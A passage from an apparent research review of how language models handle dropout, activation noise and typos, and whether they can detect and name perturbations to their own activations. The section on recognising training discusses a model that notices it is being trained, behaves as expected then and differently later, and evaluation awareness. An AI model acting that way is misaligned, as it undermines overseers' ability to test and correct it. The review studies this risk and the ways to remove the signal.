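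Caiado and Hahsler conclude that reasoning withstands dropout much better than memory. But accuracy on the reasoning task was already at chance level without dropout, so dropout could not be expected to lower it.

Their other main finding is that 10 of the 19 models were less accurate at a dropout rate of 0.1 than without dropout. These were the five largest losses:

| Model | No dropout | Rate of 0.1 |
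|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, previously fine-tuned for question answering | 73.5% | 49.7% |
| ALBERT | 64.0% | 48.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 base | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| ELECTRA | 73.5% | 67.3% |
| SpanBERT | 74.5% | 70.1% |

They recommend avoiding dropout at inference for specialised models, which they think develop brittle internal representations. The averages suggest the effect is less general. Over both tasks, mean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points at this dropout rate, or about 27 points in total across the 19 models. The five models in the table together lost almost 60 points, so the other 14 must have gained an average of more than 2 points each.

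Some of this is probably noise from the small test set, where one item counts for half a point. Running each model 100 times does not reduce this noise, because every run uses the same 200 items.

The largest losses are also suspicious, because a fault in the set-up could explain them just as well as brittle representations could. RoBERTa and ALBERT fell to chance at a dropout rate of 0.1, even though such models are typically trained at that rate. With dropout supposedly switched off, ALBERT's accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which suggests that some dropout was active.

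Finally, the figures are averages over single runs. People who use Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at inference, normally combine the predictions from many runs and use their spread to estimate uncertainty. The combined prediction can be more accurate than a typical single run. If a model gives the right label in 60 of 100 runs, a majority vote is right, but the average over single runs counts that text as only 60% correct.

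### The flat part of the curve

*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) gives the clearest accuracy curves for Gaussian noise. Jerge and Evans tested five models with roughly 7 to 47 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20B, on two sets of maths word problems and MMLU exam questions. Before answering, each model took several extra steps that fed its last hidden state (the vector normally used to compute next-token scores) back in as the next input embedding. They added Gaussian noise to that vector.

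σ is the length of the noise relative to the hidden state, so σ = 0.2 means noise a fifth as long as the vector. The tested values ranged from 0 to 50. Accuracy stayed nearly constant at low noise levels (within 2% to 5% of its original value at σ = 0.2), then fell steeply and levelled off near random guessing. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well for all five models, with R² (the share of the variation it explains) of at least 0.94.

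In a separate test on maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.0% without noise and 72.0% with a single noisy answer at σ = 0.2. Such a small difference is hard to interpret, particularly because the paper's counts are inconsistent. The 71.0% corresponds to 639 correct answers out of 900, but the table lists 1,000 questions.

These experiments do not show how a zero-shot classifier would behave at the same noise level. The models generated whole solutions, and their developers had not trained them to take a hidden state as input. With gpt-oss-20B this procedure produced unusable text even without noise, so Jerge and Evans used the hidden state from its first layer instead.

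They also estimated confidence by generating five noisy answers to each question and checking whether the answers agreed. On MMLU, Qwen's five answers agreed for 455 of 1,000 questions, and 87% of those answers were correct, compared with 65% of its ordinary answers. For gpt-oss-20B, agreement barely indicated correctness on this benchmark, with 39% of unanimous answers correct, compared with 37% of ordinary ones.

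Such curves may start flat only because few margins have crossed zero yet. Alternatively, later layers may remove much of the noise, so the margins hardly change.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved a model's activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly at a boundary. Untrained models did not have these stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and larger models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes the same effect as a plateau, which becomes more pronounced the further the measurement is from the perturbed layer.

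Both studies measured changes in a model's internal vectors or next-token predictions, not in its classification accuracy. Separating the two explanations for a classifier would require measuring both its accuracy and its margins at each noise level.

### The same σ in different models

Many experimenters report σ without dividing it by the size of the activations. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. The paper added noise to GPT-2 and LLaMA models that reason through a series of hidden vectors instead of words. For GPT-2, the noise began either at the first reasoning step or three steps later. The LLaMA figures cover all the steps.

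| σ | GPT-2, from the first step | GPT-2, three steps later | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.3% | 42.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.9% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 1 | 39.2% | 41.2% | 53.6% |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 37.4% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 32.1% | 52.3% |
| 4 | not tested | not tested | 43.8% |
| 8 | not tested | not tested | 32.6% |

Gaussian noise with σ = 2, added from the first step, lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 24 points and LLaMA's by only 2. The difference in robustness is smaller than this gap suggests, because LLaMA needs only about three times as much noise as GPT-2 to lose 10 points. If the entries of LLaMA's hidden vectors are about three times as large as GPT-2's, the two models tolerate similar amounts of noise relative to the size of those entries.

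Fornasiere and colleagues measured the highest noise levels and dropout rates at which accuracy held up. The noise level was almost 70 times as high for one model as for another, while the corresponding dropout rates differed by less than a factor of two. Dropout scales with the activations automatically, so its rates are easier to compare between models.

### Noise in GPT-2's embeddings

Gaussian noise can also enter before the first layer. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a blockchain in which computers earn rewards by answering questions with a language model. To stop them from reusing old computations, the system adds fresh noise to the prompt's embeddings each time. Wong and colleagues therefore had to check that the noise does not make the answers worse.

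They used GPT-2 and set σ to between 5% and 40% of the standard deviation of the numbers in its embedding table, which is 0.1437. Two of their tests were HellaSwag, where the model picks the right continuation of a scene from four options, and PIQA, where it picks the better of two ways to do a practical task:

| Noise relative to the embedding table | σ | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.00% | 62.00% |
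| 5% | 0.007 | 25.00% | 62.00% |
| 10% | 0.014 | 24.67% | 63.00% |
| 20% | 0.029 | 24.67% | 61.33% |
| 40% | 0.057 | 24.33% | 62.33% |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.67 points, and Wong and colleagues conclude that modest noise preserves the model's usefulness. The HellaSwag results cannot support this, because the clean score of 25% is what guessing among four options gives. PIQA is more informative, since the clean score of 62% is 12 points above chance, but the test used only 100 questions. The standard error of the clean score is almost 5 points, and with three noise samples per question, a change of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300.

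Their best evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token of a text (lower is better) and so does not depend on a few answers crossing a threshold. Noise raised GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 1.3%, from 44.80 to 45.39.

GPT-2 may tolerate this noise partly because OpenAI trained it with a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout at that rate disturbs a vector by about a third of its length, so even the strongest noise in this test was not much larger than the disturbances GPT-2 was trained with. A model trained without dropout might be more sensitive to the same relative amount of noise.

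## Eight models questioned about perturbed sentences

A model can sometimes answer a question correctly despite a perturbation and also report the perturbation. Fornasiere and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation LawZero, studied both abilities in eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Qwen3-32B and Seed-OSS 36B. They mainly wanted to know whether a model can detect changes to its activations. To interpret the results, they also had to measure each model's robustness, meaning how much dropout or noise it tolerates before it fails at simple questions.

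They perturbed only one target sentence, in every layer, so the perturbation affected the rest of the prompt only when later tokens attended to that sentence. Each question had two possible answers, and they took the model's most likely next token as its answer. They used at least 20 prompt wordings per experiment and enough trials to keep the standard error of each accuracy below 1.6 points.

### Accuracy on easy questions

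In one version of the comprehension test, the model received two sentences, one of them perturbed, and had to identify the one about animals. One sentence might describe a golden retriever chasing a ball, and the other might describe morning commuters in Tokyo. Four other versions used different pairs of topics, such as sports and music.

All eight models stayed at least 95% accurate up to a dropout rate that ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, depending on the model. The last column gives the size of the disturbance at each model's limit, relative to the block output it affects.

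| Model | Highest dropout rate with at least 95% accuracy | Relative disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (lowest of the eight) | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Highest of the eight | 0.86 | 2.48 |

Even Llama answered correctly when the disturbance was almost as large as the signal. But these limits probably overstate how well the models can read a perturbed sentence, because the other sentence is always intact and enough to answer the question. If sentence B is about cities, sentence A must be about animals, so a model that couldn't read the perturbed sentence at all could still score 100%. A closer test of a text classifier would perturb a single review and ask for its sentiment.

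The models tolerated far more than the 1% dropout that lowered accuracy in the test by Liu and colleagues, presumably in part because the question here is clean and easy and its answer is a single token. Dropout also leaves the word embeddings intact, because it affects only what the attention and MLP blocks add to them. In the first layer, attention can carry information from the embeddings of "golden" and "retriever" to the question's tokens before any perturbation has reached those embeddings. That may be nearly enough to answer a question about topics. Later layers offer some protection too. A 64-layer model makes 128 additions to each token's vector, each with its own random selection of dropped entries, so information dropped from one addition can survive in another.

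### Comparing noise thresholds

The highest standard deviation of Gaussian noise at which a model still reached 95% ranged from 0.004 to 0.27. These values depend on the size of each model's activations, and the dropout limits suggest that differences in scale explain most of the gap. Expressed as relative disturbances, the dropout limits differ by a factor of only 2.7 between the least and most tolerant models. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the dropout limit corresponds to a disturbance of 1.39 times the signal, and the noise limit is a standard deviation of 0.08. If dropout and noise of equal relative size do equal harm, the typical entry in Olmo's block outputs should have a magnitude of about 0.08/1.39, or 0.06. Measuring the outputs directly could test this.

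Researchers who steer models by adding a chosen vector to the activations have the same problem. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used a strength of 2 for a Llama model and 60 for a Qwen model. The effects were similar because both vectors had the same length relative to the surrounding activations.

Activation size also varies between layers of the same model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a fixed steering strength can be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another. Fornasiere and colleagues used the same noise standard deviation in every layer, so a model's noise limit may mostly reflect the layers with the smallest outputs.

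Dividing by the activation size makes the comparison fairer but leaves it inconclusive. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) already scaled the noise to the length of each model's activation vectors. Models with long vectors, such as StarCoder 7B, were still less robust than the OpenLLaMA models, which had the shortest vectors on average.

### Locating the perturbed sentence

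The remaining experiments test perturbation identification, in which the model answers questions about the perturbation itself. In the easiest task, the prompt contains the same sentence twice, labelled A and B, and the model must say which copy Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed. All eight models could do this, often with perfect accuracy, although shorter sentences were harder.

This task gives each model a lower limit, the weakest perturbation that it can locate more often than chance. The comprehension test gives the upper limit. Between the two, the model can locate the perturbation and still answer ordinary questions, so Fornasiere and colleagues ran their later experiments in this range. These are the ranges for Olmo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training:

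| Training stage | Dropout rate | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 0.06–0.72 | 0.01–0.08 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 0.06–0.64 | 0.02–0.07 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.26–0.66 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | 0.26–0.66 | 0.02–0.08 |

Fornasiere and colleagues compared only the scores of "A" and "B" for Olmo, because otherwise the final model often answered "neither" when the perturbation was weak, which put its accuracy below chance.

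The comprehension test also rules out the explanation that the model scores highly because it picks the altered sentence whatever the question. If it did, it would locate every perturbation correctly but get only half of the comprehension questions right. Its comprehension score in this range is at least 95%.

Models might also identify the perturbed copy because its words are improbable, as a typo would be. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability that a model assigned to the second copy with and without the perturbation. For most models, the perturbed copy was more probable, so these models can't simply be choosing the less likely text. They suspect this is because the prompt announces a perturbation, which makes an altered copy more likely. They also suggest that models may track how far the activations lie from their usual range, but did not test this.

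Olmo's accuracy at locating perturbations stayed around chance for most of pre-training and rose only in the last checkpoints (saved copies of the model), although earlier checkpoints could already answer the comprehension questions.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that the necessary information is available much sooner. In Olmo 3 32B, they added a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector to every token of one sentence out of nine. They then trained a linear classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

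| Stage of pre-training | Linear classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when all the parameters were random, the classifier reached 37.2%. Apparently, a transformer carries a trace of a strong perturbation to later tokens even without training, but has to learn how to turn that trace into an answer. Rubin and colleagues point out that the model need not use the same features as their classifier. They added a fixed vector instead of using dropout or fresh noise, so the comparison with Fornasiere and colleagues is indirect.

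### Reporting that something happened

Yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret, because a perturbation may make a model more likely to say "yes" whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added vectors that represent concepts, such as "dust" or "trumpets", and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At one setting, the score of "yes" rose by 3.19 logits relative to "no". But it rose by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes".

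The same model did much better on tasks where a bias towards "yes" could not raise its score. It picked the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy, and it often identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection.

Fornasiere and colleagues asked eight models whether a single sentence had been perturbed. Most of the models answered "yes" more often as the perturbation got stronger. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well.

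The control questions had obvious answers. When the right answer was "no", as with whether an English sentence was in French, no model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight never exceeded 6.4%. This rules out a strong tendency to say "yes" to everything but not a moderate one, because models favour the right answer to such easy questions by a wide margin. In the experiment by Hahami and colleagues, the detection question started 3.96 logits in favour of "no", so a shift of 3.2 logits towards "yes" would not have changed the model's answer.

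Questions without a right answer are a more sensitive control, because the margin between "yes" and "no" can be narrow. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues asked whether a coin they had flipped earlier had landed on heads. They report that the share of "yes" answers reflected each model's prior preference, and conclude that a push towards "yes" does not explain the detection results.

They also investigated why Olmo locates perturbations well but rarely reports one, suspecting that safety training had taught it to deny having internal states. The base model answered at chance. After supervised fine-tuning, it said "yes" more often as the perturbation got stronger. Preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, made it say "yes" less often, but the drop was even larger for questions like the one about the coin. Preference training had therefore made Olmo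 more reluctant to say "yes" whenever the answer was unclear, not only when the question was about itself.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute a larger role to preference training. They injected concept vectors into the same Olmo model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" 11.5 percentage points less often on injected trials than on clean ones, and after preference training, 9.8 points more often. Preference training therefore made its answers about concept vectors weakly informative instead of misleading, whereas its answers about dropout and noise already rose with perturbation strength before that stage.

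### Naming the perturbation

In the hardest task, the model sees one sentence and has to say whether the perturbation was dropout or noise. Fornasiere and colleagues call this "zero-shot classification", although the model is naming a perturbation rather than assigning a text to a category. A rising accuracy curve in this task means that stronger perturbations are easier to name, so it isn't evidence of robustness. As the dropout rate rose across the range used for Qwen3-32B, the model named dropout more accurately, but its accuracy on the comprehension questions fell towards 95%.

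Most models scored above chance on average, but their accuracy often fell as the perturbation got stronger. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved with strength for both perturbations. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with the average of the two rows added:

| Perturbation | Correct at lowest strength | Correct at highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
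| Average | 50.1% | 56.8% |

Qwen3-32B's 99% for dropout overstates how well it distinguished dropout from noise, because it answered "dropout" almost every time. At the lowest strength, it gave that answer in 95.8% of the dropout trials and 95.6% of the noise trials, so its answer hardly depended on the perturbation. At the highest strength, the shares were 99.0% and 85.5%.

That gap is larger than the average accuracy of 56.8% suggests, because the model's preference for the word "dropout" keeps much of the information in its scores out of its answers. If we treat each answer as a comparison between internal evidence and a cut-off, and assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both perturbations, moving the cut-off to the midpoint between the two distributions would raise the accuracy to about 74%.

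Results with different words confirm this. Qwen3-32B had almost no prior preference between "masking" and "jitter", which mean roughly the same as "dropout" and "noise". Its accuracy again rose with the strength of each perturbation, and it correctly answered "jitter" for noise up to 86.7% of the time.

### What the control labels exclude

Perhaps dropout happens to make a model favour one word and noise the other, regardless of what the words mean. If the direction of each effect were random, both would match the correct names in a quarter of models, or two out of eight, which is the number that showed the pattern.

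The best evidence against this objection comes from the control labels. Fornasiere and colleagues kept applying dropout or noise to the two Qwen models but offered 50 other pairs of labels. Some were placeholders, such as "X" and "Y", some named other operations, such as "rotation" and "permutation", and others were unrelated, such as "beer" and "wine". If the pushes were random, about 12 of the 50 pairs should have shown the same double rise. None behaved like "dropout" and "noise" or their synonyms.

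The calculation is rough because the pushes on different words in one model are not independent. However, the pattern has been partly replicated. In an earlier version of the study, Fornasiere and colleagues tested four models and found it only in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not among the four, later showed it too. Both are Qwen models, so the finding may still depend on something particular to Qwen's training.

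One of the prompts described dropout as "random neuron dropping" and noise as "gaussian noise injection", so the model did not have to recall what the terms meant. These descriptions make the task easier to understand, but they don't explain how the model connects either one with the state of its activations.

### Learning from examples

Fornasiere and colleagues then gave the models labelled examples in the prompt, in pairs of one sentence under dropout and one under noise. Most models improved with more pairs, up to nine, and three of them averaged above 75% accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B stayed around chance. Olmo's average was also close to chance, and after one pair its accuracy rose only with the dropout rate.

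Learning that one label means "strong" and the other "weak" can't fully explain Qwen3-32B's results, although a model could do well this way. After a single pair of examples, Qwen3-32B scored close to chance when both perturbations were weak but at least 60% when both were strong.

To test whether the names mattered, the experimenters swapped them in the examples, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". The two Qwen models still learned the pattern, but less well than with the correct names. If they had been learning an arbitrary code, the swap should have made no difference.

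When the labels were "X" and "Y", swapping them affected Qwen3-32B much less, and which version worked better depended on which perturbation was stronger. Gemma 4 31B also showed a weak preference for the correct names, although its zero-shot results had shown little sign of one. Its knowledge of the two words may become visible only after an example.

### Is this introspection?

The study is part of a debate that began when Lindsey injected concept vectors into Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they detected them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey considers it harder to explain how a model detects an injection than how it names the concept, since a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway. Dropout and noise avoid that problem because they don't steer the model towards any word.

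Whether the results count as introspection depends largely on the definition. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) uses a modest one, which requires a report to be accurate, causally connected to the model's internal state, and impossible for an outsider to make from the text alone. Locating a perturbed sentence meets this standard, since the text is the same whichever copy the experimenters perturb.

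In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require that the model also represent its own state as such, not merely react to it. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could be very accurate, but few people would call it introspection.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can distinguish a change in their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials they steered the activations towards a concept, and in others they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with that concept. Qwen3-32B could tell steered trials from normal ones. When it could also choose "manipulated prompt" as an answer, it failed to tell steering from prompt manipulation. They conclude that such models may detect only that something is unusual.

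Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, accept that description but not the conclusion. They argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and the change doesn't translate directly into the answer. They also found that one group of attention heads influences whether the model reports a change at all, and that one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it names.

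A general sense that something is unusual would explain why the eight models can locate a perturbation so easily. It would also fit the results of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which found that Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injected concepts, depending on the layer, but named at most 14% correctly. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Similarly, six of the eight models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested locate perturbations well but give no clear sign that they can identify which kind they are.

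The two Qwen models are harder to explain this way, because a signal that only means "unusual" cannot distinguish dropout from noise. But this does not show that they represent their own states in the sense that Singh and colleagues require. Dropout might make the sentence's vectors resemble those of a text with gaps, while noise might make them resemble those of a garbled text. "Masking" and "jitter" would then be natural descriptions of the apparent text. Nobody has tested this idea, but one could compare the perturbed activations with those for texts that have missing or scrambled words.

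Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell dropout from noise, but they are puzzled by how the model connects that difference with the right word. According to the developers' technical reports, the models in the earlier version, including Qwen3-32B, were not trained with either perturbation.

### Why other studies found noise hard to detect

Other experiments suggest that models barely notice random perturbations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concept vectors into an earlier part of a conversation and asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B about the injection. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, but by only 0.24 points with random vectors of the same length. Zou and colleagues found that models located random vectors less often than chance, in a task where they could also answer "none".

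These results don't contradict the LawZero study, because the perturbations were different. The random vectors shifted the activations in a fixed direction. Fornasiere and colleagues altered every token of the sentence with new random numbers at every layer, and calibrated the perturbation's strength for each model to make it noticeable in the locating task.

Detection also depends on the layer where the change is injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected their vectors only into the middle third of the model. In Hahami and colleagues' experiments, the ability to locate an injected sentence disappeared when the injection came after layer 8. Rubin and colleagues found that Olmo's base model located 89.6% of the altered sentences after an injection at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6. A model's failure to detect a change at one layer is therefore weak evidence that it could not detect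 the same kind of change at another.

### Recognising training

Fornasiere and colleagues worry about these abilities because some developers use dropout during training, while noise is sometimes added when a model is in use. A model that can recognise dropout might be able to tell when it is being trained. During training, answers that the developers don't want lead to updates that change the model, so it might give the expected answer then and a different one later.

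This resembles evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves differently during them. In the earlier version of the study, Fornasiere and colleagues call the dropout signal relatively easy to remove in practice. Developers can leave dropout out of training, as many already do, or switch it on during some tests so that it no longer distinguishes training from testing.

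The experiments are still far from showing that a model recognises its own training. The experimenters told the models to look for a perturbation and gave them the possible answers. They also altered only one sentence, whereas dropout in training affects the whole text and leaves no clean sentence for comparison. The final Olmo model needed a dropout rate of at least 0.26 to locate the perturbation, well above the 0.1 that developers of earlier models typically used. The base version needed only 0.06.

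Qwen3-32B answers "dropout" to nearly everything, so its report would also be a poor guide to whether training is under way. Fornasiere and colleagues propose testing models trained with dropout or noise, which might recognise these perturbations more easily. Such a test would also have to show that the model's behaviour changes even when it isn't asked about perturbations.

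## Differences between model families and sizes

Of the eight models in the LawZero study, Llama 3.1 8B tolerated the least dropout, but Qwen3-32B, four times as large, tolerated only slightly more. Typos also affect models very unevenly. Ganesh and colleagues compared 41 open models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters, on zero-shot intent classification, where the model identifies what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. For the robustness test, each model sorted 500 requests from the voice-assistant dataset MASSIVE into 60 intents, once with the original text and once with each of four changes: typos, lowercase letters, no punctuation, and swapped neighbouring words.

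The results below cover the 28 models that got more than 30% right on clean text. Lowercasing did not change the accuracy of any of them, which suggests that the requests were already lowercase. Removing punctuation made almost no difference. Word swaps reduced accuracy by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. Typos harmed some models much more than others.

Ganesh and colleagues give these drops in percentage points, but they seem to be relative drops. With 500 requests, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so the reported typo drop of 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is impossible. That model got 312 clean requests right, and losing 4 of them is a relative drop of 1.3%. The same reading gives whole numbers for the other three models:

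| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, typos | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 312 | 308 | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 321 | 299 | 4.4 | 6.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 359 | 317 | 8.4 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 259 | 192 | 13.4 | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy of all 41 models, but its relative drop in accuracy under typos was about nine times that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos, and they recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with many typos. If the drops are relative, however, Qwen2-7B-Instruct still answered more misspelled requests correctly (317 against 308).

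The typos came from only one random seed, so the smallest drop may be partly luck. Suppose the typos turned 20 of Qwen2.5's right answers wrong and 16 of its wrong answers right. The net loss is 4, but because 36 answers changed, its standard error is about √36, or 6. The model's typical loss could then easily be zero or 15. Qwen2.5 also had the lowest loss of 28 models, and the best of many noisy results is usually less good when the test is repeated. The gap of 38 requests between the two Qwen models is probably too large to be chance alone.

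Size and tokenizer can't explain that gap either. Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B have the same architecture and practically the same tokenizer, and DeepSeek built its model by further training a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B. Yet Qwen2 7B lost 4 correct answers, Qwen2.5 7B lost 42, and the DeepSeek model lost 67. The likely cause is their training, but the developers changed both the pre-training data and the later fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The DeepSeek model may also have lost some answers because it was still reasoning when it hit the 20-token limit and hadn't yet given a label.

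### Typos modelled on real typing

Random letter changes are a poor imitation of human typing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduces MulTypo, a generator that imitates mistakes on physical keyboards in 12 languages. It adds typos as follows:

1. Multiply the typo rate by the number of words to get the number of typos. A rate of 10% gives two typos in a 20-word text.
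2. Pick a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter one. Numbers are exempt.
3. Pick a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and later letters are more likely than earlier ones.
4. Replace the letter with a neighbouring key, delete it, or swap it with the next letter if the other hand types that one. Each of these has a probability of 28.25%. The remaining 15.25% of typos insert an extra letter.

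After adding a typo to a word, the generator halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors across the text. A 10% rate is much milder here than in Tao and colleagues' experiments, which applied the rate to letters instead of words.

At least 15 people per language judged whether typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half of the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a simpler generator that did not account for keyboard layout. In English, people judged the typos natural in an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the other 15. The difference was statistically significant in every language but Arabic.

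Whether realistic typos are less harmful than simpler ones depends on the task. At a 40% typo rate, Gemma 3 4B solved 43% of school maths problems with MulTypo's realistic typos and 26% with the simpler ones. Part of this gap may arise because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. On XNLI, a natural language inference test and the tested task closest to text classification, the scores were 49.3% and 48.8%, respectively.

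### Model size

The main MulTypo experiments tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 in three sizes each, 18 models in total. Only the task text had typos, not the instructions. These are the relative drops of the instruction-tuned models at a 10% typo rate, averaged over all tasks and languages. The figures in brackets are the same drops in points, calculated from the published scores.

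| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

In the Gemma family, the relative drop falls steadily with model size, but the largest model lost almost as many points as the smallest. The relative drop shrinks because the clean score rises from about 24 to 61. This is still an improvement, since the larger model had more correct answers to lose. In the Qwen family, size made no consistent difference to the relative drop or the number of points lost.

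The Gemma comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because Google also trained the larger models on more text, including text with typos. It used about 2, 4 and 12 trillion tokens for the 1B, 4B and 12B models, respectively.

By default, the prompts contained three worked examples, but the experimenters also tried zero, one and five. For Gemma and Qwen, performance on clean text improved with up to three examples, while the gap between clean and misspelled text stayed nearly the same. For OLMo, examples didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The stable gap makes it more reasonable to apply the three-example results to zero-shot prompts, at least for Gemma and Qwen.

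The mT5 family of multilingual models allows a cleaner test of size because its models share their pre-training data, tokenizer and basic design. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) tested five sizes of mT5 and four other models in six languages. They collected misspellings by comparing old and new versions of Wikipedia pages and keeping pairs of words that differed by one letter. They then inserted these misspellings into the test data for XNLI and for SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents.

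All nine models were fine-tuned for each task on clean text, so none of these results are zero-shot. The table gives mT5's averages over the six languages. The fourth column shows the XNLI drop divided by the difference between the model's clean accuracy and the chance level of 33.3%.

| Size | XNLI, clean | XNLI drop | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | SNIPS drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 69.1% | 4.5 | 13% | 0.9 |
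| 580M | 79.5% | 5.9 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 1B | 83.8% | 5.5 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 3B | 86.0% | 5.1 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 13B | 87.3% | 4.4 | 8% | 0.3 |

The smallest model had the second-smallest drop on XNLI, mostly because it was much less accurate to begin with. After accounting for this, robustness improves with size, though a model more than 40 times as large still lost over half as much as the smallest. This comparison is still imperfect because Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the three smaller models for more passes over the data and with a higher learning rate.

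In the zero-shot test with 60 intents, three of the four models in the table lost between 4 and 13 points, so the tiny losses on SNIPS don't mean that intent classification is generally robust to typos. SNIPS has seven intents, and the fine-tuned models are about 98% accurate on it, so most margins are probably wide.

### Spelling and negation in Llama 3.1

Larger models may cope better with misspelled words without getting better at noticing changes in meaning. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The three models share a tokenizer and had similar training, so the comparison comes close to isolating size. The task was to solve arithmetic word problems, not to classify text, and the prompts contained no examples.

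GPT-4o made one small change to each problem, such as a misspelling or a negation, and the researchers checked the results. About 100 problems remained for each kind of change. Their measure counts every answer whose correctness changed, in either direction:

```
U = 100 × (right answers that became wrong + wrong answers that became right) / (all answers)
```

| Change | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
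| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Active to passive voice | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of 13 changes | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each figure is uncertain because there were so few problems. The 95% interval for the spelling result runs from 5.5% to 17.4% for the 8B model and from 0.6% to 7.0% for the 70B model. The 405B model's slightly higher average is therefore weak evidence that it was less robust than the 70B model.

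Negation differs from the other changes because it often alters the correct answer. For example, one problem said that a third of the girls in a class were on the varsity team, and the altered version said that a third were not. A model that repeats the original answer gets the altered problem wrong. Otmakhova and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the problems. A larger model could be better at recovering misspelled words and still repeat the original answer.

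### Instruction tuning

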